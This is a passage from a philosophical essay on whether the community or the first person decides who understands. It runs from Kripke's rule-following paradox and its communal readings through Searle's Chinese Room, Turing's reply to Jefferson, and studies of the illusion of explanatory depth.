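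Finally, she might say that meaning addition is a basic state that does not consist in anything else. Kripke called this reply desperate. He found it mysterious that a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums and that she could know this about it directly. This objection is the weakest point in his argument. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, gives the example of a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses. The intention applies to every possible trespasser, though the landowner need not have thought of each one. If meaning addition is like that, there is a fact about what the woman means, and she does not need a community to supply one. Wright accepts that philosophers must still explain how people know what they intend without inferring it from evidence.

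### What Smith may say about Jones

If no fact makes "plus" mean addition, the same reasoning applies to every other word, and nobody ever means anything. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable". A straight solution would find the missing fact. He gave what he called a sceptical solution, modelled on David Hume's treatment of causation. On this view, there is no such fact, but our ordinary practice never relied on one. We should therefore ask when people may say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what use it is to them, instead of asking what would make it true.

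According to Kripke, Smith may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with the ones Smith is inclined to give in enough cases, particularly the simple ones. Wrong answers must look like slips in a procedure that Smith recognises. If Jones says that 68 + 57 is 115, Smith will suppose that he forgot to carry. If Jones says 5, Smith will be puzzled, and if such answers continue, he will deny that Jones still means addition, even if Jones once did. Jones may say that he means addition as soon as he feels confident that he can go on to new sums, without checking anything, but other people can overrule him.

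We also say that *if* Jones means addition, he will answer 125. Kripke thinks we use this sentence to withdraw the claim that Jones means addition when he keeps failing to answer 125, although it sounds as though a state inside Jones produced the answer.

The practice is useful because people rely on each other's answers. A customer hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples" and expects five of them. If some grocers had quus-like habits, she would need to know which ones to avoid. Kripke treats it as a brute fact that people who have had the usual training go on in the same way. He does not explain this agreement by saying that everyone has grasped the same rule, since that would bring back the fact about meaning that he has given up.

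In his view, the community is necessary because nothing would count as a mistake if we considered one person alone. She would be entitled to give whatever answer she felt inclined to give. In a community, other people can compare her answers with their own.

The sceptical solution also has a problem. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about what sentences mean, there are no facts about whether any sentence is true, including Kripke's own. Boghossian argues that the position contradicts itself. The claim that statements about meaning do not state facts relies on a notion of truth as a real property that those statements cannot have, and denying facts about meaning removes that notion. Some defenders, following the philosopher George Wilson, reply that Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects only one picture of facts about meaning, on which something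 settles in advance how we must use each word. Smith could then be stating a fact about Jones, though perhaps one that involves other people.

### Customs and institutions

Norman Malcolm reached a communal view without relying on the sceptic. In *Nothing Is Hidden* (1986) and later papers, he argued that rules exist only where people teach them, correct one another and mostly agree about how to apply them. Someone who never had any of this might make regular marks and noises, but he would not be following a rule. The agreement is part of the background and not part of the rule. A teacher who tells a child how to add does not mention what most people would answer, and nobody works out a sum by finding out what the majority would say.

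John McDowell also treats following a rule as taking part in a custom. A walker who turns left at a signpost does not usually interpret it first, because training in a custom has taught him how to respond. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that McDowell thinks the paradox arises only if we assume that all understanding involves interpretation. He therefore sees no need for a sceptical solution, although he agrees with Kripke that following a rule is communal.

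David Bloor went much further in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997). He compares rules to money. A metal disc is a coin because people treat it as one, and each of them treats it as one because the others do. Bloor thinks the same is true of the right way to apply a rule. Past examples never settle the next case. People apply the rule to each new case as their training inclines them to, and the group's response makes that application right or wrong.

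The comparison explains how a rule can bind someone who would rather ignore it, since a coin keeps its value whatever one shopkeeper thinks of it. But it does not show that acceptance makes each application of the rule correct. A forged banknote that everyone accepts is still a forgery, because the practice requires notes to be issued by the central bank. Bloor could answer that collective acceptance keeps this standard in force, but the group can still be wrong about whether a particular note meets it.

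Martin Kusch's *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006) defends Kripke's Wittgenstein against most of his critics. On Kusch's reading, the sceptic attacks the idea that an individual's mental state instructs her how to use a word and justifies her in following that instruction. The sceptical solution, on this reading, describes how people attribute meaning to one another. Several objections to Kripke succeed only if the solution is instead a formula for working out what Jones means from what most people say.

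### Brandom's scorekeeping

Robert Brandom gives the most detailed account of what members of a community do when they treat someone as understanding. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), understanding is a normative status, like being married or owing money, and speakers grant it to each other by keeping score. They track each speaker's commitments (the claims she must stand by and whatever follows from them) and her entitlements (the claims she has a right to make).

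Suppose Ann tells Ben, "This is a field mushroom." Ben then counts her as committed to the claim and its consequences, such as that it is a fungus and not a death cap, a deadly species. He may treat her as entitled to the claim by default, but if he challenges her, she has to give a reason. If he accepts what she says, he can repeat it to someone else and refer any doubts back to her. If she later calls the same mushroom a death cap, her commitments are incompatible and she must give one up.

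A parrot could learn to squawk "red" whenever it saw something red. It might identify red things as reliably as Ann does, but it would not treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green", and it could not justify calling something red. In Brandom's view, Ann understands the word and the parrot does not, because only Ann can give and ask for reasons.

Suppose Ben can see that Ann's mushroom is a death cap, and she says she is going to put it in the soup. By her own account, she has committed herself to adding a field mushroom. Ben also scores her as committed to adding a death cap, although she doesn't know it. So every scorekeeper uses his own judgment to distinguish what someone takes to be correct from what is correct. Ben may be wrong, and a third person can keep score on him.

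Brandom rejects accounts that treat "the community" as a single judge with the final word. He points out that only a community's members actually assess anything, and that no member's score is authoritative just because most of the others share it.

Critics reply that keeping score already requires understanding, because Ben has to know what follows from "field mushroom" before he can hold Ann to it. Brandom accepts this. He wants to explain meaning through norms and does not try to explain norms in terms of anything non-normative, so his account does not explain how the first norms could arise among creatures that had none. But it describes what people do more fully than Kripke's does, because Smith only compares answers, whereas Ben also asks Ann for reasons and draws consequences from what she says.

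### What Wittgenstein's text supports

Kripke treated §201 as central to the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein there describes the paradox that a rule could not determine any course of action, because every course of action could be made out to accord with it. In *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker object that Kripke neglected the rest of the remark, where Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. He explains that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows itself in what we call obeying the rule and going against it. On their reading, Wittgenstein rejects the paradox and so does not need a sceptical solution.

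They seem to be right about §201. But McDowell reads it in much the same way and still thinks that following a rule is communal, so this reading does not settle whether rules need a community. That question depends more on §202, where Wittgenstein says that obeying a rule is a practice, that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, and that nobody can therefore obey a rule "privately". Baker and Hacker take a practice to be something a person does regularly over time, which they say requires many occasions but not many people.

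The passages support different readings. In §199 Wittgenstein denies that someone could have obeyed a rule on only one occasion, which fits Baker and Hacker's reading. But he then calls obeying a rule, making a report and playing chess "customs (uses, institutions)", and it is hard to imagine an institution with one member. In §243, though, he imagines people who speak only in monologue, and says that an explorer who watched them might manage to translate their language. These people have a language even though they never correct one another's speech. A defender of the communal reading can answer that Wittgenstein does not say how they learned to talk.

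The clearest evidence against Bloor is §241, where Wittgenstein's imagined opponent asks whether human agreement decides what is true and false. Wittgenstein replies that what people *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in form of life, not in opinions. In the next remark he adds that people must also agree in their judgments to communicate, and he compares this to measuring. Carpenters could not usefully speak of a plank's length if they hardly ever got the same result when measuring it, but their agreement does not make the plank two metres long.

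### Whether a group does better than one person

In "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984), Simon Blackburn asks how adding more people could help. If one person's dispositions are finite, so are a whole community's. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add, so the sceptic can define a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers, and all the community's answers will fit both functions. Kripke's worry about the solitary speaker also applies to the community, because whatever seems right to it will be right, and it has nobody else to consult.

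Kripke had anticipated part of this. He was only describing when people say that someone means addition, and he said he was not defining the correct value of 68 + 57 as the one nearly everybody would give. Such a definition would be a dispositional theory about a group, open to at least some of the objections to a dispositional theory about one person. Kusch relies on the same distinction.

This reply answers Blackburn's point about finite dispositions, but it weakens the case against a solitary language. Boghossian observes that a description of when we in fact attribute meaning can show at most that *our* language is communal, not that every possible language must be.

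He also doubts that the description is accurate. Suppose Smith is drunk and knows he keeps making arithmetic mistakes. It would be absurd for him to insist that Jones agree with him before he credits Jones with understanding addition. So we have to amend the condition to say that Jones must agree with the answers Smith gives when Smith is adding reliably. But then the mention of Smith is unnecessary, because Smith is really requiring that Jones usually give the sum, and that condition refers only to Jones.

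A follower of Kripke can reply that Smith can learn the sum only through somebody's calculation. He can sober up, try again or ask a colleague, but this only gives him more answers to compare. This is true, and it explains why agreement is such good evidence. But Boghossian seems to be right that agreement is evidence of what the sum is. Smith asks his colleague to find out the sum, and if he later discovered that they had both misread a digit, he would stop holding Jones to their answer.

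Some philosophers accept the theory that Kripke disowned. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich holds that individuals mean by a word whatever it means in their linguistic community, and that the community's dispositions fix this meaning. His view allows for one person's mistakes, since the man who never carries adds differently from everyone else. It accounts less easily for mistakes that everyone is disposed to make. Boghossian points out that if a cow on a dark night looks enough like a horse to fool one of us, it would fool the rest of us too. If shared dispositions fix the meaning of "horse", the word applies to such cows as well as to horses, and none of us has made a mistake.

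### A person alone from birth

The lighthouse keeper is no problem for the communal view, since he grew up among other people and wrote his rules in their language. The test case is someone who has been alone since birth. Kripke allows us to say that such a person follows rules, but in saying so we take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. He thinks it makes no sense to call someone a rule-follower when we *consider* him in isolation, without reference to any community, even if he lives in a city.

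Malcolm disagrees, because the lifelong solitary has never been taught or corrected. Blackburn replies that the solitary can develop a practice by interacting with his past self through signs he made earlier.

Imagine that this man crosses a sandbank to collect shellfish and scratches marks on a rock to keep track of the tides. One mark seems to go with safe crossings. One day he sees it, crosses and nearly drowns. Afterwards he scratches out the mark and makes a different one. He has apparently corrected himself, with the sea as his only check.

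A defender of the communal view will say the sea showed that the crossing was dangerous, not that the man had misused the mark. We call it misuse because we have already assumed that the mark meant "safe", and the sceptic can suggest that it meant "safe until today". This is a good reply to someone who thinks practical failure alone fixes a meaning. But the reply gives no reason to favour a village over the man, because the sceptic can say the same about a village that crosses the sandbank together.

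A group does have one practical advantage. In *Man as the Measure*, his review of Kripke's book, Pears asks whether a solitary Crusoe's use of words might slip without his noticing. Crusoe's memory could drift along with his usage, so each new use would seem the same as the last. Several people are less likely to drift in the same direction at the same time, and they will notice when they no longer agree. This makes a group more reliable than one person, but it doesn't show that one person cannot follow rules.

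According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudine Verheggen adapts an argument of Donald Davidson's to give a stronger reason why language requires other people. She argues that to have a language, a person must be aware that she could be mistaken, and that she can gain this awareness only by talking with someone else about things they both encounter. If so, someone who had always been alone could not have a language. But the argument requires only one other person, not a community with settled standards. Whether it succeeds depends on whether a man who had always been alone could have learned from his encounters with the sea that he could be mistaken.

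### When everyone is wrong

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that one step failed. The theorem is true, but nobody produced a correct proof until 1976. Before Heawood found the error, the people best qualified to judge would have said, wrongly, that Kempe understood why four colours were enough.

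This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that acceptance makes a performance correct. Mathematicians say the proof was already invalid in 1885, not that it became invalid in 1890. Bloor's best reply is that correctness depends on acceptance in the long run, and that mathematicians did eventually accept Heawood's objection. But they accepted it because he had described a map on which Kempe's method failed, and the method would have failed on that map even if Heawood had never found it.

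Brandom can describe the episode more easily. Heawood kept score on everyone else and judged that they had committed themselves to a step they were not entitled to. Being in the majority did not make them right. He persuaded them with reasons they already recognised, since they all agreed that a single counterexample defeats a general method.

An error in the standards themselves is harder to describe. Suppose everyone alive woke tomorrow inclined to say that 68 + 57 is 5, found this obvious and could not be talked out of it. Kripke can say that *we*, as we are today, would deny that those people meant addition. By their own standards they would be making no mistake, and nobody would be left to correct them. Those who think that arithmetic or a speaker's intention determines the answer will say that everyone would be wrong if they still meant addition, while those who think that meaning depends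 on a practice will say that the meaning of "plus" would have changed. No real community has come close to this case, but errors like the one about Kempe's proof are common.

### Three strengths of the communal claim

"The community decides who understands" can mean that acceptance *makes* a performance correct. Bloor holds this view, which is a constitutive claim about each verdict. If it were true, a student whose examiners all passed her work could not have misunderstood the subject, and an examiner who wondered whether the panel had been too generous would be confused. Kempe's proof counts heavily against it, as does the fact that people who check a result are trying to find out more than what the others think.

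A more moderate claim is that nothing can be correct or incorrect unless there is a practice. Chess would have no legal moves if nobody had ever played it or laid down its rules, but it does not follow that a move is legal whenever both players let it pass. Malcolm and McDowell hold something like this, and it fits what Wittgenstein says about form of life. The claim is still constitutive, but it is about the existence of standards and not about particular verdicts, so a whole community can be wrong about a performance by the standards that its own practice supports. It remains doubtful whether the practice must be shared. It obviously must be for chess, or for a language that people use with each other, but neither Kripke nor Malcolm has shown that it must be for the man on the sandbank.

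The weakest claim is that acceptance is good evidence of understanding. Someone can believe this and still think that understanding consists in an ability, an internal model or an experience. The strength of the evidence depends on who accepts the candidate and how they reach their judgment. Ten examiners provide little more evidence than one if nine of them copied the first one's mark, but a good deal more if they questioned the candidate separately and tried to catch her out. It also matters whether they have judged similar candidates correctly before and, since communities sometimes disagree, whether other competent people share their standards. Evidence of this kind cannot show that the examiners' acceptance is what makes a candidate understand.

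## The case for judging understanding from the first person

Ten examiners who question a candidate separately all have to judge her understanding from what she says and writes. She seems able to judge it more directly, because she can tell whether the words mean anything to her. People who start from the first person think we learn what understanding is from this experience. They also think that someone or something could satisfy every examiner without understanding at all.

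### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most of us would say that the man did not eat it, although the story never states this. The program could give such answers because its designers had supplied general information about what happens in restaurants.

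Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell it from Japanese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass back. He does not know that they call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that readers cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the usual way, and readers outside find both sets of answers equally good.

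His argument against the claim that the program is enough for understanding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The third premise is Searle's first-person judgment that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories, which he says is quite obvious to him. The English stories serve as a control because the man, the judges and the quality of the answers are the same in both cases. But he knows what the English words mean and not what the Chinese ones mean, and the judges cannot see this difference from his answers.

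Beran (2014), in *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test*, notes that the room can be read as a possible experiment that would refute Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must converse so well that a questioner cannot tell it from a human being. On that reading, the example proves nothing unless somebody can check, independently of the answers, that the test gave the wrong result. The man in the room can do this from his own knowledge.

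A follower of Wittgenstein can also conclude, from outward behavior, that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. If someone opened the door, put a hamburger and a shoe in front of him, and asked which one a certain Chinese word refers to, he could only guess. He seems to understand Chinese only to judges who see nothing but his written answers, so the example counts against judging by written answers alone, but not against other outward criteria.

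Searle could answer that the man did not need the hamburger to find out. This is true, and it is the most persuasive part of the introspective case. Nobody who overhears a conversation in a language she doesn't know needs a test to discover that she cannot follow it. But Wittgenstein's man who keeps exclaiming "Now I have it!" is just as sure that he understands, and he is wrong. Introspection may therefore be an excellent way to detect total incomprehension but a poor way to confirm understanding.

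### Whether the man can speak for the system

Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man does not understand Chinese. They argue that the whole system, which includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, does understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, they object that the example focuses on the wrong agent. The man does the job of a computer's processor, and people who think a computer understands stories do not usually think its processor does so by itself.

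Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some critics suggest that he would now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another.

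He also asks what reason there is to believe in the second subsystem, other than that the right answers come out. He and his critics disagree about whether the right answers are enough. If input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, he says, his stomach would understand too, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

Searle's demand for a reason is fair, but his inference from the man to the system doesn't work. A man cannot tell how much sugar is in his blood, yet cells in his pancreas respond to it. So his failure to find something in himself does not show that no part of him has it. Nobody thinks the pancreas understands anything, but we don't base that judgment on its owner's report that he has no understanding of blood sugar.

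The man would also report the same thing whatever the rule book contained. In one of Searle's variations, the man works with water pipes instead of symbols, and each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He follows English instructions to turn valves until the right answer comes out. He still has no idea what the story is about, and Searle concludes that even this much formal structure is not enough for understanding. The man would be equally ignorant if the book were an enormous list of questions and replies. Someone who holds a model-based account thinks the difference between simulating a brain and looking up replies matters a great deal, but it would not change the man's report.

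Another difficulty arises if someone outside passes in the Chinese for "Do you understand Chinese?" A native speaker would say yes, and since the answers match a native speaker's, the man will pass out symbols that mean something like "Yes, of course." There are now two first-person statements, an English one that denies understanding and a Chinese one that claims it. Searle believes the English one because he thinks the man is the only subject in the room. A defender of the systems reply can say that the Chinese statement was never about the man. The man's word settles whether he understands Chinese, but we can't use the two statements to settle whether the system does, because we first have to know whose statements they are.

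Searle allows that things other than human brains might understand. He calls the brain a machine, and he thinks Martians with a different chemistry might understand things too. The man's handling of the Chinese symbols lacks intentionality, the feature of thoughts by which they are about something, such as hamburgers. Searle attributes intentionality to the brain's causal powers and compares it to photosynthesis, which depends on the right chemistry and might or might not be possible with a different one. He relies on the first person to show that something is missing, but he does not say that it is a feeling.

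### What it is like to understand

Other philosophers think the missing thing is experience. A box with a round hole and a square hole can sort discs from squares as reliably as a child can. In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson considers why we regard the sorting as a mental ability in a person but not in such a box. He thinks the main reason is that we take the box to have no experience. He therefore defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and holds that only a mental being can have mental properties. By this definition, a machine without experience could not understand a subject at all, even if its answers were perfect.

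Strawson says he is expounding an intuition, not offering an argument. He also accepts that the word "mental" has no precise boundary. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual parts of the brain, can respond to things they have no experience of seeing. If such a person can still sort circles from squares, Strawson thinks there may be no single right answer about whether that ability is mental.

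His requirement cannot explain the Chinese Room by itself, because the man is conscious throughout. If he lacks an experience, it must be something more specific than consciousness. Strawson tries to identify it with an example of two listeners. Jacques speaks only French and Jack speaks only English, and they listen to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different. Strawson attributes the difference to an experience of understanding the words, which Jacques has in addition to hearing the sounds. Jack lacks that experience, and on this view so does any system that handles French without conscious experience, however well it summarises the news.

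Sceptics reply that the whole difference may be sensory. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous stream. Images come to his mind, and perhaps a jolt of alarm. To avoid this, we might look for a case where the words stay the same, such as this sentence:

*The book the man the girl knew wrote sold well.*

Many readers at first see only a string of unconnected words. Then they understand the sentence: the girl knew the man, the man wrote the book, and the book sold well. The letters on the page have not changed, but the experience of reading them has. A determined sceptic can still attribute this to a new rhythm in the reader's inner voice. It is hard to think of a case that would completely rule this out, but the explanation seems to omit the most obvious change, that the sentence now makes sense.

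David Pitt went further in 2004, arguing that conscious thought has its own phenomenology, which means what a mental state is like for the person who has it. He argued that this phenomenology differs from that of any sensation, varies from one thought to another, and gives each thought its content. His main evidence is that people can tell directly which thought they are having. A woman who is thinking that the shops are shut knows, without observing her own behaviour, that she isn't thinking that today is Tuesday. Pitt believes she could not know this so directly unless she experienced the two thoughts differently. If he is right, a machine without experience that prints "The shops are shut" does so without consciously thinking that the shops are shut.

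Pitt's view gives the introspective side its best answer to Wittgenstein and Kripke. They compare whatever comes before the mind to a picture of a cube or a peculiar headache, which a person could interpret in more than one way. Pitt can reply that someone who has the experience of thinking about addition is already thinking about addition, and so doesn't need to interpret anything.

Critics can question whether direct self-knowledge needs this explanation, since a mind might register which thought it is having through a reliable process with no special feel. Even if Pitt is right about thoughts, he hasn't necessarily explained understanding. A pupil may consciously think that the formula for his series is n² + n − 1 and still be unable to work out the next number.

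### Believing and grasping

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) distinguishes believing something from grasping it. In one of his examples, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows the dangers from data about millions of people. She gives up for good when a colleague who also smokes develops lung cancer. The illness teaches her nothing new about the risks, but she now grasps what she had only believed. Another example is Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but she seems to grasp this properly only when she leaves the room and sees something red.

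Bourget compares two theories of grasping. The inferential theory explains it by a thought's role in reasoning, while the phenomenal theory, which he defends, explains it by conscious experience. On his view, a system that performs tasks without conscious experience could hold a great deal of correct information and grasp none of it.

Bourget's version of the theory accommodates Wittgenstein's observation that someone can understand a word while asleep or thinking about something else. Bourget distinguishes the brief episode of grasping something from the lasting condition of having grasped it, which he suggests is a disposition to have such episodes when needed. Mary, even when she is asleep, still grasps what red is like. So understanding could be an ability, as Wittgenstein suggested, and still involve experience, because it would partly be an ability to have certain experiences.

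A defender of the inferential theory will say that Jane's belief simply began to affect what she did. Bourget agrees that grasping tends to improve reasoning and decisions, but he treats the improvement as a result of grasping. The two theories give different results for a smoker who has no moment of insight. Suppose she buys fewer and fewer cigarettes after her colleague's diagnosis, and only months later notices that she has come to take the danger seriously. The inferential theory implies that she grasped it. Bourget could say that she must have had the experience without noticing it. He allows that brief thoughts may occur without our being aware of them, and he would have to say the same about conscious episodes of grasping. That would save his theory but make it harder to test, and it would weaken the smoker's authority about what she had grasped.

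Large numbers raise a different problem. The volume of the Sun is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Bourget can calculate with this figure, but he says that what goes through his mind is consistent with the numeral standing for a number ten times as large. He also notes that 7 × 100 = 700 is easy to see, while the same fact in binary notation, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is much less obvious. If we grasped the numbers themselves, he argues, the fact would be equally obvious in both notations. He concludes that we mostly grasp the symbols and the rules for using them, and that these let us emulate thinkers who do grasp the numbers.

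An accountant who adds up millions would then have something in common with the man in the Chinese Room. Most of us would still say she understands the accounts. She can explain each figure, find a misplaced zero and tell the directors whether they can afford a new factory. The man in the room can do nothing comparable with his symbols. Perhaps she lacks a vivid sense of how much a billion is. If so, she can understand her subject very well without grasping, in Bourget's sense, everything in it.

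This suggests that experience may add something valuable that is different in kind from what examiners test. McSweeney supports this reading in *Why Mary Left Her Room*. She endorses Bourget's arguments that grasping is phenomenal and not inferential, and describes it as the act of matching what one's experience presents with what one's thought represents. In her view, the result is not a kind of knowledge or belief.

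Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, thinks that experience has little to do with whether words have meaning for a system. Among other evidence, he cites experiments on semantic priming, in which a word can affect how people respond to a related word. Some of these experiments suggest that people can process meanings unconsciously, which counts against the idea that processing meaning always requires an experience. They are weaker evidence that people can follow a proof or take a danger seriously without an experience, and the participants were capable of experience.

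### The sonnet and the polite convention

The demand that a machine must feel something is as old as the modern computer. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, made it in a speech to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, which the British Medical Journal published as *The mind of mechanical man*. Crosthwaite recounts the speech in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. It would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though he thought it would be easy to make one signal such feelings artificially.

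Part of this demand goes beyond understanding. A translator can understand a love sonnet without being in love, and Jefferson was comparing machines with the whole brain. But if a machine wrote a sonnet with no awareness of having written anything, it would be natural to doubt that it understood the poem.

Turing (1950) replied to Jefferson in the paper that introduced his test. In its most extreme form, Jefferson's argument implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, and Turing observed that it makes conversation difficult, since A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the opposite. People usually avoid the argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was sure that Jefferson was not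 a solipsist, and so expected him to accept the test.

Turing added that examiners already use a version of it. In an oral examination, or viva voce, they try to find out whether a student really understands something or has learned it like a parrot. He imagined one for a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". When the examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

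Turing's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine only to play back a recording. It also works against someone who refuses to credit any other being with thought unless he can be that being. But Jefferson's demand concerned what a machine must have, while Turing's argument is about how we could know that the machine has it. Searle makes the same distinction when critics ask how he knows that other people understand Chinese. He replies that the issue is what he attributes to them, not how he knows that they have it. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness but said that we need not solve it before answering the question he was interested in. So he declined Jefferson's demand fairly openly, much as he had replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

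Turing's choice between solipsism and his test also leaves out a reasonable middle position. Searle says we credit dogs and apes with mental states for two reasons: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. Both reasons apply to other people, but the second does not apply to a digital computer, so someone can reject solipsism without accepting the test.

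Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, if we knew nothing else about it. He thinks we would change our minds on learning that a formal program produced all its behaviour. On his view, then, humanlike behaviour is a reason to credit the robot with a mind, but further facts can override that reason. The weakness of his position is that being made of similar material can help us identify minds only in things made like us. He calls it an empirical question whether Martians understand anything, but gives no method for answering it.

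### Requiring experience without trusting reports

Even if understanding requires experience, it does not follow that we should find out whether a machine has experience by asking it. A hospital may accept only blood donors of a certain group, but it identifies them by testing their blood rather than relying on what they say.

Defenders of the first-person requirement have good reason to distrust what a machine says about itself. Jefferson thought it easy to build something that signalled feelings it did not have. If asked, the Chinese Room would say that it understands Chinese, and Searle must regard this answer as false. Turing pointed out that, on the extreme view he attributed to Jefferson's argument, a person who had been the machine and felt it thinking could describe those feelings, but nobody would be justified in taking any notice.

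She should be equally wary of a machine that says no. In November 2023 Lyre asked ChatGPT whether it understood its own texts, and it answered that it lacked true comprehension or awareness. He suspected that OpenAI had trained it to avoid any suggestion of consciousness. Someone who believes that language models have no experience will agree with the answer but cannot count it as support, because different training might have produced a confident yes. Researchers have since tested whether models' reports about themselves are accurate, but a model could describe its own processing accurately without experiencing anything.

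A defender of the first-person requirement might look at what the system is made of, as Searle does, or she might accept that she cannot tell whether it understands. Strawson thinks that every being either has the capacity for experience or lacks it, even where we cannot know which. For example, we cannot say where experience begins as we move from viruses through amoebas to insects. Similarly, a machine might understand, or fail to, without anyone ever being able to find out. This position is consistent, but it does not help a school decide whether a program may mark essays. The school will have to rely on how well the program marks, and the defender can agree with that decision while refusing to say that the program understands the essays.

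She could come to trust a machine's reports if somebody showed that they depended on its experience, so that it claimed to understand when, and only when, it had the relevant experience. We have some reason to believe this of other people, since they are built as we are and learned the word "understand" much as we did. To show it for a machine, researchers would need another way to tell when the machine was having the experience, which would make its reports unnecessary.

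## Whether self-reports of understanding can be trusted

Experience is hard to measure from outside, but researchers can check much of what people claim when they say they understand something. They can ask someone how well they understand the way a zip works, then see whether they can explain it. They can test a machine in much the same way.

### How well people know what they understand

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied people's self-reports of understanding in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required them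 to understand the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and Mills and Keil (2004) found it in second and fourth graders who rated their understanding of mechanical devices. One likely reason people judge their knowledge of facts more accurately is that facts are easy to check in one's head. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Mongolia can try to recall it and see whether a name comes to mind. If she wonders whether she understands a zip, she can picture one and remember using it without working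 through how it closes.

In three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that after people tried to explain how a zip works, they reported knowing less about how snow forms as well as about zips. Perhaps a difficult explanation makes people less confident about everything, rather than simply revealing a gap in their knowledge of zips. If so, their rating after explaining, which is also a self-report, is not necessarily more accurate than the one before. A drop in ratings is therefore weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a wrong explanation.

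People may also misinterpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves carry music. Similarly, participants who say they understand can openers may mean that they can open a can, which may be true. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge.

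It is also easy to overstate how common such overconfidence is, or the effect of exposing it. According to the Dunning–Kruger effect, most people who are not experts overestimate their skills. Some of the effect is a statistical artefact, though researchers still debate how much. People who score badly partly through bad luck will look overconfident on average even if their self-ratings are only imprecise. Another group reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain policies in detail, but Humiston, in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, notes that this finding has not replicated consistently.

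### The reasons people give

People can also be wrong about why they did something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it might have.

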